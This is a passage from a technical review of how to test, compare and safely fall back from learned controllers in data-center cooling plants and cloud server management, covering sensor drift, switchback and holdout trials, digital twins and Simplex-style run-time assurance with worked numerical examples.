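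To find such a fault, an operator needs a measurement that doesn't pass through the suspect sensor. Physics supplies one in the form of an energy balance. Water that flows at a rate $\dot m$ and warms from $T_{\text{in}}$ to $T_{\text{out}}$ carries away heat at the rate

$$\dot Q = \dot m\, c\,(T_{\text{out}} - T_{\text{in}}),$$

where $c$ is about 4.19 kJ per kg per °C. If the water cools only the servers, this should nearly equal the electricity they use. With 1,000 kW of servers and 40 kg of water a second (invented numbers), the water warms by about 6 °C. If the supply thermometer reads 1 °C too low, the calculated rise is 7 °C and the calculated heat is about 1,170 kW, 17% more than the servers can produce. Electricity meters don't depend on the thermometer, so no amount of control by the local loop can hide the mismatch.

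The balance shows that something is wrong but not which instrument is at fault, since a flow meter that read 17% too high would give the same result. A second balance can narrow it down, because the heat a chiller releases into the condenser water should equal the heat it took from the chilled water plus the electricity its compressor used. If the servers' electricity and the condenser side agree with each other but not with the chilled-water figure, the fault is probably in the chilled-water instruments. Fans, pumps and heat leaking through walls make these comparisons inexact by a few percent, so small sensor errors may go undetected.

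Redundant sensors can reveal smaller errors. The difference between two thermometers in the same pipe hardly depends on weather or load, so a cumulative-sum test works better on the difference than on either reading. If the daily average of the difference normally scatters by 0.1 °C, a test with the usual settings would detect a 0.1 °C offset in about ten days. Luo and colleagues' comparison between a chiller's outlet and the common supply pipe works in the same way. When two sensors disagree, a third can show which one is wrong.

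Redundant sensors don't help if their errors have the same cause. Thermometers of the same model and age may drift in the same direction, and calibrating them all against one faulty reference gives them the same error. A different kind of instrument is safer. Server fans, for example, respond to the air that reaches them, independently of the policy's own thermometer. NREL puts the increase in fan speed between 25 and 33 °C at up to 30%, so air that was 1 °C too warm could make the fans turn nearly 4% faster at the same computing load.

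If good measurements are expensive, an operator can combine a few of them with many cheap ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues do this for labels, and the calculation carries over to thermometers:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{mean of all cheap readings} + \text{mean of (true} - \text{cheap) in the checked cases}.$$

Suppose the installed sensor averages 26.5 °C over 10,000 readings, and in 20 checks a calibrated thermometer reads 0.9 °C higher than the sensor on average. The corrected mean is 27.4 °C. The many readings keep random noise low, and the checks remove the bias, however inaccurate the sensor is. This works only if the technician makes the checks at random times. If all 20 were made on cool mornings and the sensor's error grows in the afternoon heat, the corrected mean would still be too low.

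## Comparing the learned policy with the fallback while both are in use

After a drift alarm, the operator still has to find out whether the fallback would now do better than the learned policy. For hour $t$, let $E^L_t$ be the energy the plant would use under the learned policy, and $E^F_t$ the energy it would use under the fallback with the same load and weather. The saving is

$$s_t = 1 - \frac{E^L_t}{E^F_t}.$$

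Only one controller can run the plant at a time, so the meters record the energy used under that controller, and the operator has to estimate how much the plant would have used under the other.

| Method | Source of the estimate for the fallback | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Switchback test | Other days on the same plant | One controller's effects fade before the other's data count |
| Holdout | Other rooms, racks or servers | The units don't affect one another |
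| Shadow control | Commands the fallback calculates but doesn't send | Someone can predict what those commands would have done |
| Statistical baseline | Past energy use under the fallback | The plant still responds as it did then |
| Reweighted logs | Cases where the policy happened to act as the fallback would | Such cases exist, and their probabilities are known |
| Digital twin | A simulation | The simulation is accurate under both controllers |

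### Switchback tests

A switchback test compares the learned policy with the fallback by alternating between them on the same plant. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the design to dairy studies from 1938 and 1941 that alternated each cow's diet. Cows differ so much in milk yield that comparing two diets on the same cow can be more precise than giving each cow a single diet. Cooling plants also differ from one another, and an operator may have only one to test on.

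The main difficulty is carryover, the effect of one controller on the period after it hands over. If the rules leave the chilled water cold at midnight, the learned policy starts its day with cooling whose energy use was counted against the rules. Hu and Wager assume that the influence of an action shrinks to at most $e^{-k/t_{\text{mix}}}$ of its original size after $k$ steps, while outside conditions may change in any way. They prove that the error of a simple comparison then falls no faster than $T^{-1/3}$, where $T$ is the length of the test. Halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times without carryover. Discarding the data from a burn-in period after each switch nearly restores the faster rate.

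As a hypothetical example, suppose the true saving is 10% and, after each switch between controllers, the plant's power use moves to its new level with a time constant of one hour. A test that switched every two hours would measure a saving of only 2.4%. Switching once a day would give 9.2%, and discarding the first two hours of data after each switch would raise that to 9.9%.

Switching controllers less often makes a switchback test less precise, because precision depends on the number of times the experimenter assigns a controller, as *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) points out. According to *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024), one should switch less often the longer the carryover lasts, and more often the larger the immediate effect is relative to the carryover.

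Choosing the controller at random each day protects the comparison from anything else that follows a two-day cycle. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, tested random switching against the conventional method of comparing energy use before and after a change. It used two years of hourly energy data from 639 buildings and added the calculated effect of a different chilled-water temperature, so the true saving was known. Random switching was more accurate, with a median improvement of 74%, and typically took 36 weeks instead of 104. It also came much closer to the true saving when something unrelated changed during the test, such as the building's hours of use.

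A test that switches randomly between the learned policy and the fallback in December measures the difference between them under that December's conditions. Hu and Wager note that inferring July's effects from it requires further assumptions. In a cooling plant, the conditions include the state of the heat exchangers as well as the weather.

### The Trane trials

In 2022, Luo and colleagues published results from switchback tests at the two Trane sites, where the learned controller and the site's rules ran the plant on alternate days for three months. Alternating daily gave both controllers similar weather, and because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every other Monday, every other Tuesday, and so on. The team discarded data from the two hours after each handover. They sorted the remaining hours into bands of outdoor temperature and building load, compared the controllers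 within each band, and averaged the differences, weighting each band by the time spent in it.

The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The paper gives no margin of error. Assuming daily noise of 8%, 45 days per controller would give each estimate a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. That would rule out zero savings at either site, but the difference between the sites could still be due to chance.

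The averaging method also affects the reported saving. In the earlier example, the controller saved 15% in mild hours and 5% in hot ones. If the plant spent half its hours in each but used four fifths of its energy in the hot ones, weighting by time would give 10%, while the true saving would be 7%. Luo and colleagues don't specify whether they averaged percentages or kilowatts, and their controller saved a larger percentage at low load. If they averaged percentages, their figures of 9% and 13% probably overstate the share of total energy saved.

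At the site whose results the paper plots over time, the savings grew during the trial. The paper suggests that the model improved with more data, that software fixes helped, or that autumn weather left more room to save. Alternating between the learned controller and the rules can't separate these explanations, since all three would widen the gap between the two. The learned controller also retrained every day, so the result is an average over a series of policies, and the final policy might have scored differently.

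### How many days a comparison takes

Suppose a policy saved 10% in validation, and the operator wants to detect a fall to 5%. After adjustment for weather and load, daily energy use still varies with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 8\%$. The operator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of $\delta = 5$ percentage points. The number of days needed under each controller is

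$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{0.95} + z_{0.80})^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 8^2 \times (1.645 + 0.842)^2}{5^2} \approx 32,$$

where the $z$ values are points on the normal distribution that correspond to the two error rates. With the controllers alternating, the test takes 64 days. Smaller losses take much longer to detect:

| Fall in savings | Days per controller, 4% noise | Days per controller, 8% noise |
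|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8 | 32 |
| 4.09 points | 12 | 48 |
| 2 points | 50 | 198 |

The middle row shows the entire advantage of the best policy Zhang and colleagues trained. With 8% noise, an operator would need more than three months to detect the loss of that advantage.

The formula treats the validated 10% as exact. If that figure came from a test of the same size, it has its own sampling error, and each test would need about 64 days per controller.

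The plant may also change during the test. If the saving fell steadily from 10% to 5% over the 64 days, the test would measure an average of 7.5%, and the chance of detecting the fall would drop from 80% to about 35%. If a heat exchanger were cleaned halfway through, the result could be an average over two plant conditions, neither of which the policy will face in future. A sequential test can stop early if the evidence is strong, but it can't make the days before and after the cleaning equivalent.

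Correlation between neighboring days causes false alarms in drift tests, but it shortens this comparison. If a day with unusually high energy use tends to follow another, alternating the controllers exposes both to those days. With a correlation of 0.5, strict alternation would need about 11 days per controller, instead of 32 without correlation. Randomizing the order within each pair of days would need about 16, a modest increase that protects against an undetected two-day cycle.

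### Phaidra's tests on liquid-cooled GPU clusters

The learned policy and the fallback can be compared much faster on temperature control than on energy use, because a GPU cluster's load may change suddenly many times a day and each change serves as a small experiment. Phaidra sells a learned controller for coolant distribution units. A conventional controller reacts only after a sensor detects warmer coolant, which delays the response by three to five minutes, according to Phaidra (2026). The learned controller instead monitors the racks' power draw and changes the unit's setpoints within about ten seconds.

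Phaidra reports testing both controllers on live systems, including an NVIDIA cluster that was training language models and racks of GB200 processors run by the cloud company CoreWeave. When the load rose suddenly, the coolant overshot its target temperature by 75–80% less under the learned controller than under a well-tuned conventional one. Phaidra's product page, *Liquid Cooling Agent*, describes a reduction in temperature spikes from 5–6 °C to about 1 °C. For a 100 MW cluster, Phaidra gives a proportionally larger reduction, from 3–5 °C to less than 0.5 °C.

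Phaidra's *Creating AI agents for gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX Blueprint* (2025) describes training a controller on a digital twin and then testing it on GB200 systems while the load rose from 30 to 70%. The test compared the conventional controller with the learned one, both before and after the learned one had several hours of practice on the real system. The learned controller did better than the conventional one even before this practice, and improved further with it. Using the same load increase for all three tests removes much of the workload uncertainty that makes energy comparisons slow.

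All these figures come from the vendor and its partners. The announcements don't give the number of load changes, the length of the tests or the spread of the results. They cite a joint white paper with NVIDIA, CoreWeave and the data center developer Applied Digital for the method. The learned controller also received power readings that the conventional one didn't use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning. A hand-written rule that raised the coolant flow whenever rack power rose might achieve much of the same improvement, and testing one would show how much of the benefit comes from learning.

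Less overshoot doesn't save energy by itself. Phaidra expects the savings to come when operators respond by supplying warmer water, which reduces the chillers' work. Testing for those savings would again require measuring energy over weeks.

### Holding out part of a plant

An operator can also run the learned policy in some rooms or racks and keep the rest on the rules. Both groups then have the same weather, but heat can move between them. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated five cold days in a heated building with an optimizing controller in a quarter of the floor area. The controller let that zone cool slightly, and the zone's heating cost fell from $10.17 to $8.34, an apparent saving of 18%. But heat flowed in from the rest of the building, where the cost rose by $1.21. The building as a whole saved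 $0.62, or 1.5% of its bill.

They derive the size of the error. With two zones and a steady energy price,

$$\frac{\text{overestimate}}{\text{true saving}} = \frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}},$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ is the heat that flows between the zones per degree of temperature difference, and $\alpha_{10}$ is the same quantity between the controlled zone and the outdoors. In the example the ratio is 2, so the apparent saving is about three times the true one. For a room with no outside walls, $\alpha_{10}$ is zero and the whole apparent saving is false.

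A row of racks in the middle of a server hall is much like that room. If its policy supplies warmer air, neighboring cooling units may have to remove some of the extra heat. The theorem covers savings from changing a zone's temperature, assuming a fixed cost per unit of heat. It doesn't cover savings from making a chiller run more efficiently, but operators can't test those savings separately in a hall that shares chillers with its neighbors.

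This problem affects much of the field evidence. Khabbazi and Kircher cite a review of 80 papers on trials in commercial buildings. In 46 of them, the controller ran only part of the building, and none of those 46 explicitly accounted for heat from adjacent zones when reporting savings. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) reviews 12 other trials and averages their savings, weighted by the length of each trial. Savings averaged 15% in trials that controlled whole buildings and measured both controllers, 26% in trials that controlled whole buildings but compared the result with a simulated controller, and 36% in trials that measured both controllers in only part of a building. The most careful comparisons therefore gave the smallest savings, although the method may not explain the entire gap because the buildings and controllers also differed.

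### Narya and repairs that lose their merit

Holdouts work better among servers that fail independently. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system in Microsoft's Azure cloud that predicts which servers will fail and chooses how to respond. It can leave a server alone, stop placing new customers on it, move customers' virtual machines elsewhere, restart its operating system or send it for repair. Before Narya, Azure used one fixed plan for every predicted failure.

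The engineers kept experimenting because the best action changes over time. Restarting a server may work well while most faults are temporary, but moving its customers becomes better as permanent faults become more common. A warning sign can also stop predicting failures. For example, a drop in processor speed might predict a failure until an update starts lowering the speed to save energy.

In its first mode, Narya assigns each flagged server one of the candidate actions with equal probability and counts the interruptions to virtual machines. A server keeps the same action throughout an experiment, because two faults on one machine are probably related. The effects of an action take 10 to 30 days to observe. Two experiments never produced a winner, and the others took 12 to 140 days, with a median of 29.5.

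Once an experiment has a winner, Narya uses that action everywhere and starts a new test only if interruptions increase. This would miss a rejected action that becomes better while the winner stays the same. A second mode, based on a bandit algorithm, avoids this by continuing to try every allowed action. It picks the apparently better ones more often and gives results less weight as they age. The engineers found that a minimum exploration rate of 10% worked best when Narya flagged fewer than 100 servers a day, and 5% when it flagged more.

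The approach helped with servers that reported a storage timeout. In January 2020, leaving them alone seemed slightly better than moving their customers. In late March, moving the customers became consistently better, and the bandit algorithm switched to doing that. Levy and colleagues never learned what had changed. They estimate that adapting reduced interruptions by 3.7 to 13.9% compared with always using either action. Across all experiments that month, Narya reduced interruptions by 26% compared with the old plan. Choosing the best tested action from the start would have reduced them by 35%.

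### What a holdout costs

Each day on the fallback loses the energy the policy would have saved. In an invented example, a plant uses 1,000 kWh an hour on the fallback, and the policy would save 10% of that. A day on the fallback then wastes 2,400 kWh, or $240 at $0.10 per kWh. The table shows two ways to run the earlier test for a fall in the saving from 10% to 5%, with the cost calculated as if the policy still saved 10%.

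| Days on the fallback | Length of test | Fallback days | Lost savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 64 days | 32 | 77 MWh, $7,700 |
| One in ten | 176 days | 18 | 43 MWh, $4,300 |

The smaller holdout costs less but takes nearly six months, which gives the plant more time to change. An operator could combine the two by splitting time equally between the policy and the fallback after a repair or a drift alarm, and running the fallback one day in ten otherwise. *Novel M&V* (2024), from the Center for the Built Environment at Berkeley, describes a random-switching method tested on an office controller in Chicago. The method likewise lets the operator keep updating the estimate over the long term.

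A permanent one-in-ten holdout would cost this plant about $8,800 a year in extra energy, or 1% of what it would use under the rules. That cost shrinks as the policy gets worse, reaching zero if the policy saves nothing, and the fallback days save money if the policy uses more energy than the rules.

### Shadow control and statistical baselines

In shadow control, one controller runs the plant while the other receives the same readings and calculates commands that the plant does not carry out. At the Trane sites, the learned controller could send recommendations before an operator set the plant to accept them. Comparing the two controllers' commands is safe and takes little effort. The comparison showed, for example, that the rules kept the condenser water at a fixed setpoint while the learned controller usually chose a lower one.

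The shadow log doesn't measure what effect the unsent commands would have had. The shadow controller's inputs also come from a plant that the learned policy is running. For example, a rule that starts a second chiller when the first is nearly full never triggers if the learned policy already has both running at 60%. The log then records what the rules would do next from a state the plant might never have reached under those rules.

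Levy and colleagues give an example from server repair of how analysis without intervention can mislead. Among servers that logged a certain disk error and on which nobody acted, 85% failed within seven days. The seemingly obvious remedy of moving customers away hardly helped early in the experiment, because most of the virtual machines couldn't move in time. A benefit emerged only after months, mainly from keeping new customers off the failing machines. Restarting the operating system had done well in a few offline tests, but it failed on all 51 live servers on which the team tried it.

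A statistical baseline estimates how much energy the fallback would use under today's conditions. An analyst fits the model to records from a period when the fallback was in control, with weather and load as inputs. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* reports that even the best building models often have errors of 15% or more. Such errors are as large as many of the savings the models are supposed to measure.

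A baseline that fits old records well can still be wrong after the plant changes. In the earlier fouling example, a baseline from the clean plant would show the policy 9% behind the rules, even if the rules were also performing worse by then and the policy was actually 5% ahead. Cleaning the plant would cause the opposite error, crediting the policy with improvements due to the technicians' work.

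The fallback can also change in ways that are hard to define. In July 2020, a firmware update caused one of Narya's warning rules to flag many healthy servers. Narya's estimated savings jumped because the old plan would have disrupted customers on all of those servers. But Levy and colleagues reasoned that engineers would have noticed the problem and fixed the old plan if it had still been in use, and they published a lower, corrected figure alongside the original. An operator who compares a policy with last year's rules must also decide whether to account for the adjustments people would normally have kept making to those rules.

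### Reweighting logged decisions

If a policy sometimes chooses at random, its own logs can show how another policy would have done. Let $Y_i$ be the cost of case $i$, $a_i$ the action taken in situation $s_i$, and $p_i$ the probability with which the running policy chose that action. The estimated average cost of the fallback $\pi_0$ is

$$\hat V(\pi_0) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_0(a_i \mid s_i)}{p_i}\, Y_i.$$

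A case gets a weight of zero if the policy did something the fallback would not have done. Among the remaining cases, less likely ones get more weight.

Suppose the fallback leaves every server alone, while the running policy leaves alone 90% of 1,000 servers with mild faults and 10% of 1,000 servers with severe faults. Servers left alone average one interruption each if their faults are mild and nine if they are severe. A simple average over the servers the running policy left alone is 1.8 interruptions, which is too low for the fallback because most of those servers had mild faults. Weighting each of them by one over the fraction of its group left alone gives $(900 \times 1/0.9 + 100 \times 9/0.1)/2{,}000 = 5$, the correct average for leaving all 2,000 alone.

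Narya logs the probability of each action for this purpose. Levy and colleagues used the logs from February and March 2020 to estimate that replacing equal assignment with the bandit algorithm would have reduced interruptions in the running experiments by 14.4%.

Logs from a rule-based controller usually can't support this calculation. If the rules always supply water at 7 °C in a given situation, the logs contain no cases at 9 °C to weight, however many years they cover. The logs that Luo and colleagues started with came from a rule-based controller and had this flaw.

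Estimating the fallback's performance from the learned policy's logs is hardly easier than the reverse in a cooling plant. Their controller explored only 5% of the time and chose among up to 100,000 combinations of settings, so it would rarely match the fallback's rules exactly. Actions also affect later conditions, so the two must match over a whole sequence of decisions. Even with a 95% chance of matching at each five-minute step, all 288 decisions in a day would match only about once in 2.6 million days. Reweighting therefore suits separate decisions with a few options, such as repairs, much better than continuous control of a chiller plant.

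### Pre-evaluation in a digital twin

A digital twin can run both controllers under identical weather and load, which a real plant cannot do. Zhang and colleagues built this into DCVerse, the platform behind the simulated savings of up to 4.09%. It stores several learned policies, each of which can generate an action at every step. The twin simulates these actions, moves unsafe ones to the nearest safe setting and identifies the best, which an engineer can check before it is applied to the plant. An operator could use the same procedure to compare a policy with the rules after a repair, without running the worse controller in the real plant.

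In the twin, the policies always kept temperature and humidity within limits. The best policy outperformed the one that controlled only the air handlers because it used less pump power. Of the six quantities that Zhang and colleagues checked against plant records, pump power had the largest average error, 2.89%, so the ranking depends on the least accurate part of the twin.

A twin can also match its records well and still be untested under the conditions where the new policy would operate. In Jadhav and Liu's Frontier data, the warm-water flow never fell below 113 kg a second. If the winter flow of about 200 kg a second is also 2.9 times the safe minimum, that minimum is about 70 kg a second, well below the recorded range. If an optimizer set the flow that low, the twin's predictions would rest on its modeled physics, with no measurements to confirm them.

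A twin calibrated on drifted sensors will repeat their error, because calibration adjusts the twin until its output matches the readings. If the chilled-water supply thermometer reads 1 °C too low in the earlier example with 1,000 kW of servers, the plant appears to remove 17% more heat than it does, and the calibrated twin will overestimate the chillers' cooling by a similar amount. Checking the twin against more readings from the same thermometer would not reveal the error, since the two would agree closely. In a comparison of energy use, part of the error would cancel because both controllers run on the same twin. It would not cancel in a check of the temperature limits, so a policy that overheats the racks could pass. Calibration therefore has to include instruments that don't share the fault.

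A twin that is somewhat wrong can still shorten a randomized switchback test. On each day of the test, the twin predicts how much energy the fallback would use, given the weather and load. The analyst subtracts this prediction from the energy measured at the real plant and compares the remainders between the two controllers. If the twin's predictions are always 100 kWh too high, the error is the same for both controllers and cancels out. If the predictions explain enough of the daily variation to cut the noise from 8% to 4%, detecting the fall from 10% to 5% takes 8 days per controller instead of 32.

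### Why a better policy can still be unsafe

A learned policy can beat the fallback and still be unsafe. If both controllers break the same limits about equally often, as they did at the Trane sites, the comparison suggests that changing controllers didn't increase violations, but the rate may still be unacceptable.

Judging safety also takes more data than judging savings. Thirty-two days can be enough to detect a five-point loss of savings, but by the rule of three, 32 days without a violation rule out only a daily violation rate above about 9%, even if the days are independent. An operator therefore has to judge safety against fixed limits, using stress tests and measurements of spare capacity. The comparison with the fallback can then help the operator decide whether a policy that passes is worth having.

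A learned policy can also look better than the fallback because it uses up the margin that made the fallback safe. Suppose a learned controller cuts temperature spikes from 5 to 1 °C, and the operator responds by supplying water 4 °C warmer. While the learned controller works, the peak temperature is the same as before and the chillers use less energy. If the fallback takes over at the new water temperature, the 5 °C spikes return and the peak is 4 °C higher than it was originally.

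## Falling back safely, and keeping the fallback itself valid

When a learned policy stops meeting its limits or loses its advantage over the conservative fallback, control should revert to the fallback. This protects the plant only if the fallback works under the conditions at that time, which change over the years just as they do for the learned policy.

### The Simplex design

Engineers call the general approach run-time assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces to methods for testing and updating controllers on safety-critical systems. Simplex combines a high-performance controller that lacks a safety proof, a simple, trusted backup, and a monitor that switches between them.

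*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a system saved a student pilot over Arizona in 2016. The student, who was the unverified controller in this case, passed out in a hard turn, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The monitor predicted a crash, and the backup rolled the wings level and pulled up.

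The monitor has to act before anything breaks a limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit the wall yet, but it can no longer stop. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of states within the limits, and let $\phi_b(t; x)$ be the state the plant reaches a time $t$ after the backup takes over in state $x$. The recoverable set is

$$\mathcal{R} = \{x : \phi_b(t; x) \in \mathcal{A} \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}.$$

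The plant stays within its limits, whatever the learned policy does, under three conditions:

1. The backup can keep the plant within its limits from every state in a known set $\mathcal{R}$.
2. The monitor hands over control before the plant leaves $\mathcal{R}$.
3. The backup and the monitor don't share the learned policy's faults.

Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers can then replace the high-performance controller without verifying safety again. This suits a policy that is retrained every night. But $\phi_b$ depends on the plant as well as on the backup, so a change in the plant can make the proof out of date even if neither controller changes.

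### How ageing weakens the guarantee

At a steady load of 1,800 kW, the invented plant with two chillers can recover from any acceptable water temperature while it is clean. Fouling reduces its capacity below the load, so it can no longer recover from any of them. The recoverable set at that load is then empty, even though the backup's code hasn't changed.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address a related problem in mobile robots. They calculate the recoverable region in advance for many combinations of operating conditions, and a monitor then assembles the region that fits the current ones. The monitor switches to a backup too late if the estimated region is too large, and unnecessarily if it is too small. It can also choose among several backups. On their robot, each decision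 took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, so computing time would not be an obstacle in a cooling plant. The difficulty there would be knowing the current conditions, since someone would have to measure each chiller's remaining capacity.

The margin needed to switch to the fallback in time also changes. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common technique is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin based on the state's maximum rate of change and the length of a time step. Denser servers raise that rate, and a worn machine may take longer to respond.

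The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the high-performance controller, not against faults that also affect the backup or the monitor. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the example of an operating-system fault that crashes either one. In a data center, the two controllers may also share a network, a power supply or a thermometer. If the thermometer drifts, a monitor that reads the same thermometer would not detect the drift. *GURU* (2026) reports that the nuclear industry's main worry about shared faults is a software fault common to every identical copy, and that its established defense is to use different designs. A second copy of the learned policy is therefore a poor backup. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor for the same reason. These measures don't help if the fault is in the chiller, because both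 controllers depend on it.

### How early to switch

In an example with invented numbers, the air in a server hall is 8 °C below its limit. If the running chiller stops, the air warms by 2 °C a minute and reaches the limit in four minutes. The backup needs five minutes to start another chiller, so even if the monitor switches to the backup at once, the air will be 2 °C over the limit by the time that chiller starts.

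The headroom $h$ must satisfy

$$h \ge r\,(t_d + t_s),$$

where $r$ is the rate of warming, $t_d$ is the time the monitor takes to react, and $t_s$ is the time the backup takes to restore cooling.

| Situation | Warming per minute | Total delay | Headroom needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant as tested | 2 °C | 5 minutes | 10 °C |
| Chiller start slowed by wear | 2 °C | 6 minutes | 12 °C |
| The same, with a monitor that takes a minute to react | 2 °C | 7 minutes | 14 °C |
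| The same, with twice the server power | 4 °C | 7 minutes | 28 °C |

The monitor must switch to the fallback while the air is still at least 10 °C below its limit, or 12 °C once wear has lengthened the chiller's start to six minutes. If the monitor were still set to 10 °C by then, the air would exceed the limit by 2 °C. This problem would not have shown up in any reading beforehand, because a chiller that takes longer to start may still cool normally once it is running.

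If the limit is 27 °C, the top of ASHRAE's recommended range, a hall with 10 °C of margin is at 17 °C, which is below the bottom of that range. No sensible temperature threshold would therefore trigger the fallback early enough. The operator could keep a second chiller running at part load, store enough cold water for the first few minutes, or have the monitor act on lost cooling capacity before the air warms. Running a second chiller uses energy that a learned policy would tend to save, so the operator has to impose it as a constraint.

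### Smooth transfer, dwell times and partial reversion

A sudden change of controller can itself disturb the plant. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) gives pacemakers as an example of a device that is sensitive to small changes in control, and proposes mixing the two controllers' commands:

$$u = (1-\sigma)\,u_L + \sigma\,u_F.$$

Here $u_L$ is the learned policy's command, $u_F$ is the fallback's, and $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 during the transfer. Jäger and colleagues object that the two commands can partly cancel each other, and that the mixture is hard to prove safe. Some commands also have no useful average. For example, a plant can run one or two chillers, but not one and a half.

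A simpler method for a cooling plant is to start the fallback from the current setpoints and limit how fast it changes them. The time this takes counts toward $t_s$. An extra chiller should start immediately, while fan speeds and valve positions can change gradually.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of ending a reversion. An unlatched system returns control to the learned policy as soon as the plant is back in the safe set. If the policy still has the same fault, it pushes the plant out again and the fallback brings it back. The two may alternate until they wear out a valve or a drive. A latched system waits for a separate release condition before returning control. In the hall above, the monitor might switch from the learned policy to the fallback when the headroom falls to 10 °C and switch back only when it has risen to 14 °C.

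A minimum dwell time also prevents rapid alternation by keeping the fallback in control for a set period. Two hours would suit a plant like those in the Trane trials, where chillers could not switch on and off more often than every two hours. The dwell time should apply only to the fallback, because applying it to the learned policy would stop the fallback from taking over if something went wrong soon after the policy regained control.

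The operator can also revert one machine or one type of command and leave the rest under learned control. This disturbs the plant less and keeps more of the savings, but it can create a combination that nobody has tested. The best policy that Zhang and colleagues trained made the water colder and slowed the fans. If the monitor returned only the water temperature to rule-based control, the racks would get warmer water while the fans stayed slow. Commands that compensate for one another should revert together.

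Safety filters intervene even less, changing a proposed command only as much as safety requires. Jäger and colleagues point out that a filter can switch on and off repeatedly near a limit and wear out the equipment. The filter may also have to solve an optimization problem at every step, which matters more for a robot than for a chiller that receives a command every five minutes.

### SOL and its three agents

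Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) applied these ideas in *SOL* to the programs, called agents, that manage servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. They counted 77 kinds of agent and estimated that 35% could benefit from learning on the server itself. A model that learns there learns from customers' jobs that nobody has seen in advance, so engineers can't test it fully before use.

SOL splits each agent into a Model, which learns and predicts, and an Actuator, which acts. They run in separate loops, so the Actuator can still take a safe action if the Model is late or has stopped. Each agent's developer must supply four kinds of safeguard.

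| Problem | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Each reading must pass a test, such as a range check | Discard the reading before the Model learns from it |
| Inaccurate model | Compare its predictions with results at regular intervals | Use a cautious default, while the Model keeps learning |
| Late predictions | Every prediction has an expiry time | Stop waiting and take a safe action |
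| Harmful actions | Measure the effect on customers or the server directly | Undo the action and pause the agent |

A fifth function stops the agent and restores the server's normal state. Any engineer on duty can run it without knowing how the agent works, even if the agent has crashed.

The first agent, SmartOverclock, uses reinforcement learning to decide every second whether to raise a processor's clock speed from 1.5 GHz to 1.9 or 2.3 GHz. It tries a random speed 10% of the time. Wang and colleagues broke the model so that it always chose the highest speed, then ran a job limited by its disk, which gains nothing from a faster processor. Power use rose by 268% without the model safeguard and by 18% with it. The broken model did well on another job, which always benefits from higher speeds, so an operator watching only that job would have had no reason to suspect a fault until the workload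 changed.

When 5% of the readings were out of range, performance on a test job fell by 17% without data checks and didn't fall with them. In another test, a prediction was delayed by 30 seconds just as a job went idle. An agent that waited for the prediction used 36% more power, while SOL's Actuator stopped waiting after five seconds and returned the frequency to 1.5 GHz, which limited the increase to 3%.

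SmartHarvest lends a customer's idle processor cores to other work, based on a prediction of how many the customer will need in the next 25 milliseconds. It discards readings from periods when the customer is using every core, because they don't show how many more the customer could have used. Similarly, readings from a chiller at full output don't show how much more cooling was needed. This check kept the increase in the customer's 99th-percentile response time well below 10%, compared with as much as 40% without it.

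The third agent, SmartMemory, moves less-used data to slower, cheaper memory while trying to keep at least 80% of accesses in fast memory. On a workload chosen to be hard to learn, it met that target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% with all of them. The Actuator's check corrected sudden violations immediately. When the model stayed wrong for longer, that check alone took several minutes to get SmartMemory back to the target, whereas the model check prevented the violation.

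These are good results, but the experiments used a single server and injected faults that closely matched what the safeguards check for. A range check would not catch a reading that is wrong but plausible. The experiments also don't show how often the safeguards would interrupt a healthy agent in production. Falling back is easier for SOL than for a cooling plant, because a processor can return to its normal speed almost instantly, however old it is.

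### Learning online with a fallback

*Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) uses a fallback to let a policy make mistakes while it learns on a running system. In its simulation, a load balancer distributes requests among ten servers of different speeds. For each request, the policy picks a server and decides how long to wait before sending a duplicate to another one. Duplicates reduce delays when the servers are lightly loaded but can overwhelm them when load is high.

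If any server's queue reached 100 requests, a fallback took over and sent each new request to the shortest queue, without duplicates. It stayed in control until every queue was empty, and then the policy resumed.

Training also penalized the policy whenever the fallback was active. Without this penalty, an untrained policy would have scored better by breaking the limit quickly, because the fallback did better than the policy's random choices. Mao and colleagues proved that if the best policy never enters an unsafe state, forbidding those states doesn't change which policy is best. This condition matters for cooling because the most efficient policy may run so close to a limit that a cautious monitor would exclude it.

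The workload changed suddenly three times during the experiment, when the share of small requests increased, the request rate doubled and the servers' speeds were shuffled. After each change, the policy let a queue grow past 100, the fallback drained it, and the policy gradually adapted. The longest queue stayed below 300 and response times stayed below 100 milliseconds. In a run without the fallback, queues grew out of control within the first 1% of the experiment. The adapted policy's response times were 9.8% lower than the best fixed rule's on the first workload and 11.5% lower on the third, which had a higher load.

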